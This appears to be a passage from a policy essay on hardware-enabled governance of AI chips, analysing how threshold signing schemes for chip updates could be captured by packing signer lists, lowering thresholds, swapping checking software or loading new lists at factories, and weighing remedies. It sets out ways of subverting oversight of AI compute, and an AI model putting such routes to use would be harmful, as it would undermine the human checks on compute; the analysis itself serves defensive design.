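Under the approver model, each update would also expire, for example after three months, so that chip owners couldn't keep using old rules. A chip with an expired update would lock down. But if the approvers couldn't agree on the next update in time, every chip would lock down, and any approver could use that threat to demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version.

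Somebody could pack the vote on extensions even though new rules need unanimity. Suppose two of three approvers want stricter rules and refuse to extend the current version, which pressures the third to negotiate. If two allies of the third approver join the list, those three can outvote the other two and extend the old rules indefinitely, while the third approver continues to veto new ones. The two reformers wouldn't sign an update that added those allies, but the factory could put the longer list into new chips without their signatures.

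Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a single approver grant an extension. One added approver would then be enough to keep the current rules in force. They warn that an approver might sign a stricter update and secretly extend the old version for use in its own data centres. To prevent this, they suggest keeping each approver's key inside a secure device that numbers or dates everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. Such a device could also stop a holder from approving two different signer lists for the same period.

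### Comparing remedies for a 5-of-9 scheme

The table shows what would happen under several rules if five of the nine holders tried to add allies. The middle column shows how many new keys could approve decisions without any of the original nine. The last column assumes that the five holders add five keys, unless the rule forbids it.

| Rule | New keys that could act alone | Refusals needed to block |
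|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed at five | 5 | 10 of 14 |
| Threshold fixed at five-ninths of all keys | 12 | 7 of 14 |
| Old and new lists both sign the change | 5 | 10 of 14 |
| Five of the original nine must also sign every later decision | No number is enough | 5 of the original 9 |
| Delay of 90 days before the change takes effect | 5 | 10 of 14 after the delay |
| Cap of nine keys | None allowed | 5 of 9 |

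A proportional threshold raises the number of new keys needed for packing from five to twelve. This margin is useful if somebody independent checks each new holder, but almost worthless otherwise.

Having both the old and new keyholders sign the change, as The Update Framework requires, doesn't help here unless the old keyholders keep a say afterwards. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes such a rule for a multinational effort to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. New investors could dilute the founders' votes, but a country that joined later couldn't become a founder.

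The second requirement protects only the major decisions. If the project issued new members five votes for every hundred existing votes, the US share would fall from 52 to 49.5 per cent, and the United States would lose its majority on all other decisions. Issuing equity would therefore need to count as a major decision.

A delay does little against five determined allies, who can wait. It is more useful against theft, because it gives the real holders time to notice. According to the software company Lit Protocol, attackers took about $285 million in April 2026 by tricking two signers in a cryptocurrency project's 2-of-5 scheme, which had no delay.

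Delays are more useful if the outvoted holders can act during them. Suppose any four of the nine can cancel an addition within 90 days. The addition then succeeds only if at least six holders support it or stay silent. This resembles a requirement for six signatures, except that a holder who has lost a key can't object and so doesn't count against the addition.

It would be hard to apply to AI chips, however. In Petrie and Aarne's design, updates can reach a chip through any channel, so that chips without an internet connection can receive them. An owner who liked the longer list of keyholders could deliver the update and leave out the objections. The licence that each chip periodically needs could state whether anyone had objected, but then the keyholders would also have to trust whoever issued the licences.

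The simplest protection is a cap on the number of keyholders. Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to write rules that restrict future rules, because ideas such as "don't disadvantage a particular state" are difficult to define precisely. A cap avoids that problem because a chip can check the number of keyholders. But five keyholders who can approve any update could also approve one that deletes the cap, so it would have to be in a part of the chip that no update can change. Petrie and Aarne note that such permanent commitments are hard to repair if they turn out to contain a security flaw.

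Any of these protections is less of a burden if replacing a key is a separate operation from adding one. A holder could replace a key by signing the new one with the old one, perhaps with a short delay in case a thief is signing. The other holders don't need to agree, because the number of holders, the threshold and the balance between factions all stay the same.

The holder of a lost key can't sign for a new one, so the others would have to approve the replacement. Replacing a key should take as many signatures as adding a keyholder. Otherwise five holders could declare the other four keys lost and give the replacements to allies.

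Once routine replacements have their own rule, the scheme can make additions difficult without risking its daily work. It would probably be sensible for a 5-of-9 scheme to require seven signatures to add a holder or replace a lost key, and to raise the threshold whenever the number of holders grows. Five colluding holders would then be two signatures short, and two lost keys wouldn't block a change. A cap on the number of holders seems worth adding only if the founders are confident they won't need more during the life of the chips.

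The designers can also limit what a packed majority could win. In the system that Chandra and colleagues propose, an agent can't get more compute than a safety ceiling certified through outside evaluations, even if it has captured the entire electorate. This makes packing less valuable, but it also gives people a reason to capture the body that certifies the ceiling.

### Newcomers and captured lists

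The original nine keyholders may be the wrong ones, or may become so later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists users, technical contributors, safety researchers, investors and affected communities among those who might have a stake in how developers build AI. It leaves open who should participate and how much power each should have. A country that builds its first large data centres ten years after the scheme begins would have a reasonable claim to a key.

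Requiring seven signatures doesn't exclude such a country, but it lets the existing holders decide whether to admit it, and that decision affects their own power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a coalition of democracies partly because each member would fear losing power to the others and insist on checks and balances. The same fear could make members turn away legitimate newcomers. A rule that gives every new member a fixed, modest share might make admission less threatening, but somebody would still have to decide who qualifies.

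Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a bloc of smaller states act as a single approver, which would include them without adding many approvers. In the 5-of-9 scheme, a newcomer could join a bloc that already has a key, and there would still be nine keyholders. But each bloc would need its own voting rule, and somebody could pack a bloc with new members. If that changed how the bloc used its key, it would have the same effect as replacing one of the nine keyholders. The number of members in each bloc would therefore need protection too.

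Protecting the number of members can also keep bad members in control, as Poland's fixed number of judges makes it harder to outvote a captured court. In a key scheme with a fixed threshold, however, blocking additions does not prolong the power of corrupt holders who already meet the threshold. If approval takes five keys and five of the nine holders are corrupt, they can approve anything, and they still can after the scheme adds a hundred honest holders. Only removing some of the corrupt holders or raising the threshold would stop them.

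In a 5-of-9 scheme, five corrupt holders can block every decision by refusing to sign. Adding one honest holder would give the four honest incumbents the fifth signature they need, but if adding a holder takes seven signatures, the corrupt five can prevent it.

One solution would be to give the keys staggered expiry dates, so that the holders change gradually, as judges on a captured court do under fixed terms. This would work only if the holders couldn't choose their own successors. Aarne and Petrie's proposed "baseline ruleset", a limited set of uses that a chip would always allow, would also reduce the harm, because owners could still run small workloads if the holders let an update expire. But Aarne and Petrie think including it in early versions would be technically very challenging.

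### The threshold, the software and the next generation of chips

Changes to the threshold, m, need the same protection as changes to the number of keyholders, n, because protecting n achieves little if m is easy to change. Lowering the threshold from five to four has almost the same effect as adding a tenth key and giving it to an ally. After either change, a faction with four keys can act alone, and blocking it takes six refusals. The main difference is that a lower threshold helps any four holders, including the faction's opponents, while an added key helps only the person who controls it.

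The software that checks the signatures needs the same protection. Five holders could approve an update that makes the chip accept a single master key, and anyone who checked only the list would still see nine names and a threshold of five. A rule requiring seven signatures to lengthen the list would therefore also have to cover changes to the code that enforces it. It would have to cover its own repeal too, because otherwise five holders could repeal it and then add new holders.

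The remaining option is to make new chips with a different list of keyholders. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that monitoring chip production is feasible because the supply chain is so concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need, and no alternative comes close in scale and quality. In the worst case, governments could halt production of new chips. Secret factories can't make frontier AI chips today, and the paper predicts that this will stay true for the next few years. But if smaller amounts of compute become dangerous, simpler chips will be enough to cause harm, and secret factories will become more practical.

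Inspectors could look for altered chips during normal production. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of about one in a thousand finished devices. If somebody slipped 1,000 altered chips into the supply, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With 5,000 altered chips, the chance would be over 99 per cent.

A longer signer list on a whole generation of chips would be much easier to find, because inspectors would see it on the first chip they examined. It is less clear whether anyone could then refuse the chips. Aarne and Petrie imagine an international body overseeing production, with staff from each major bloc at the factories. If that body admits members and settles disputes by simple majority, a group of states could enlarge it and then approve the new list, much as South Africa's government enlarged the Senate before removing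 voting rights. Giving each original holder a veto over the list on new chips would prevent this, but it would also let any one of them delay a whole generation of hardware.

Holders and outsiders could find many of these weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to state publicly who can stop a system. The statement should include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. The operator of a key scheme could likewise state who can add a key to its signer list, since when, and with how many signatures. Independent observers could then watch someone try to add a tenth key with one signature too few, and then try to add it by lowering the threshold, by replacing the checking software, and by loading a different list at the factory.
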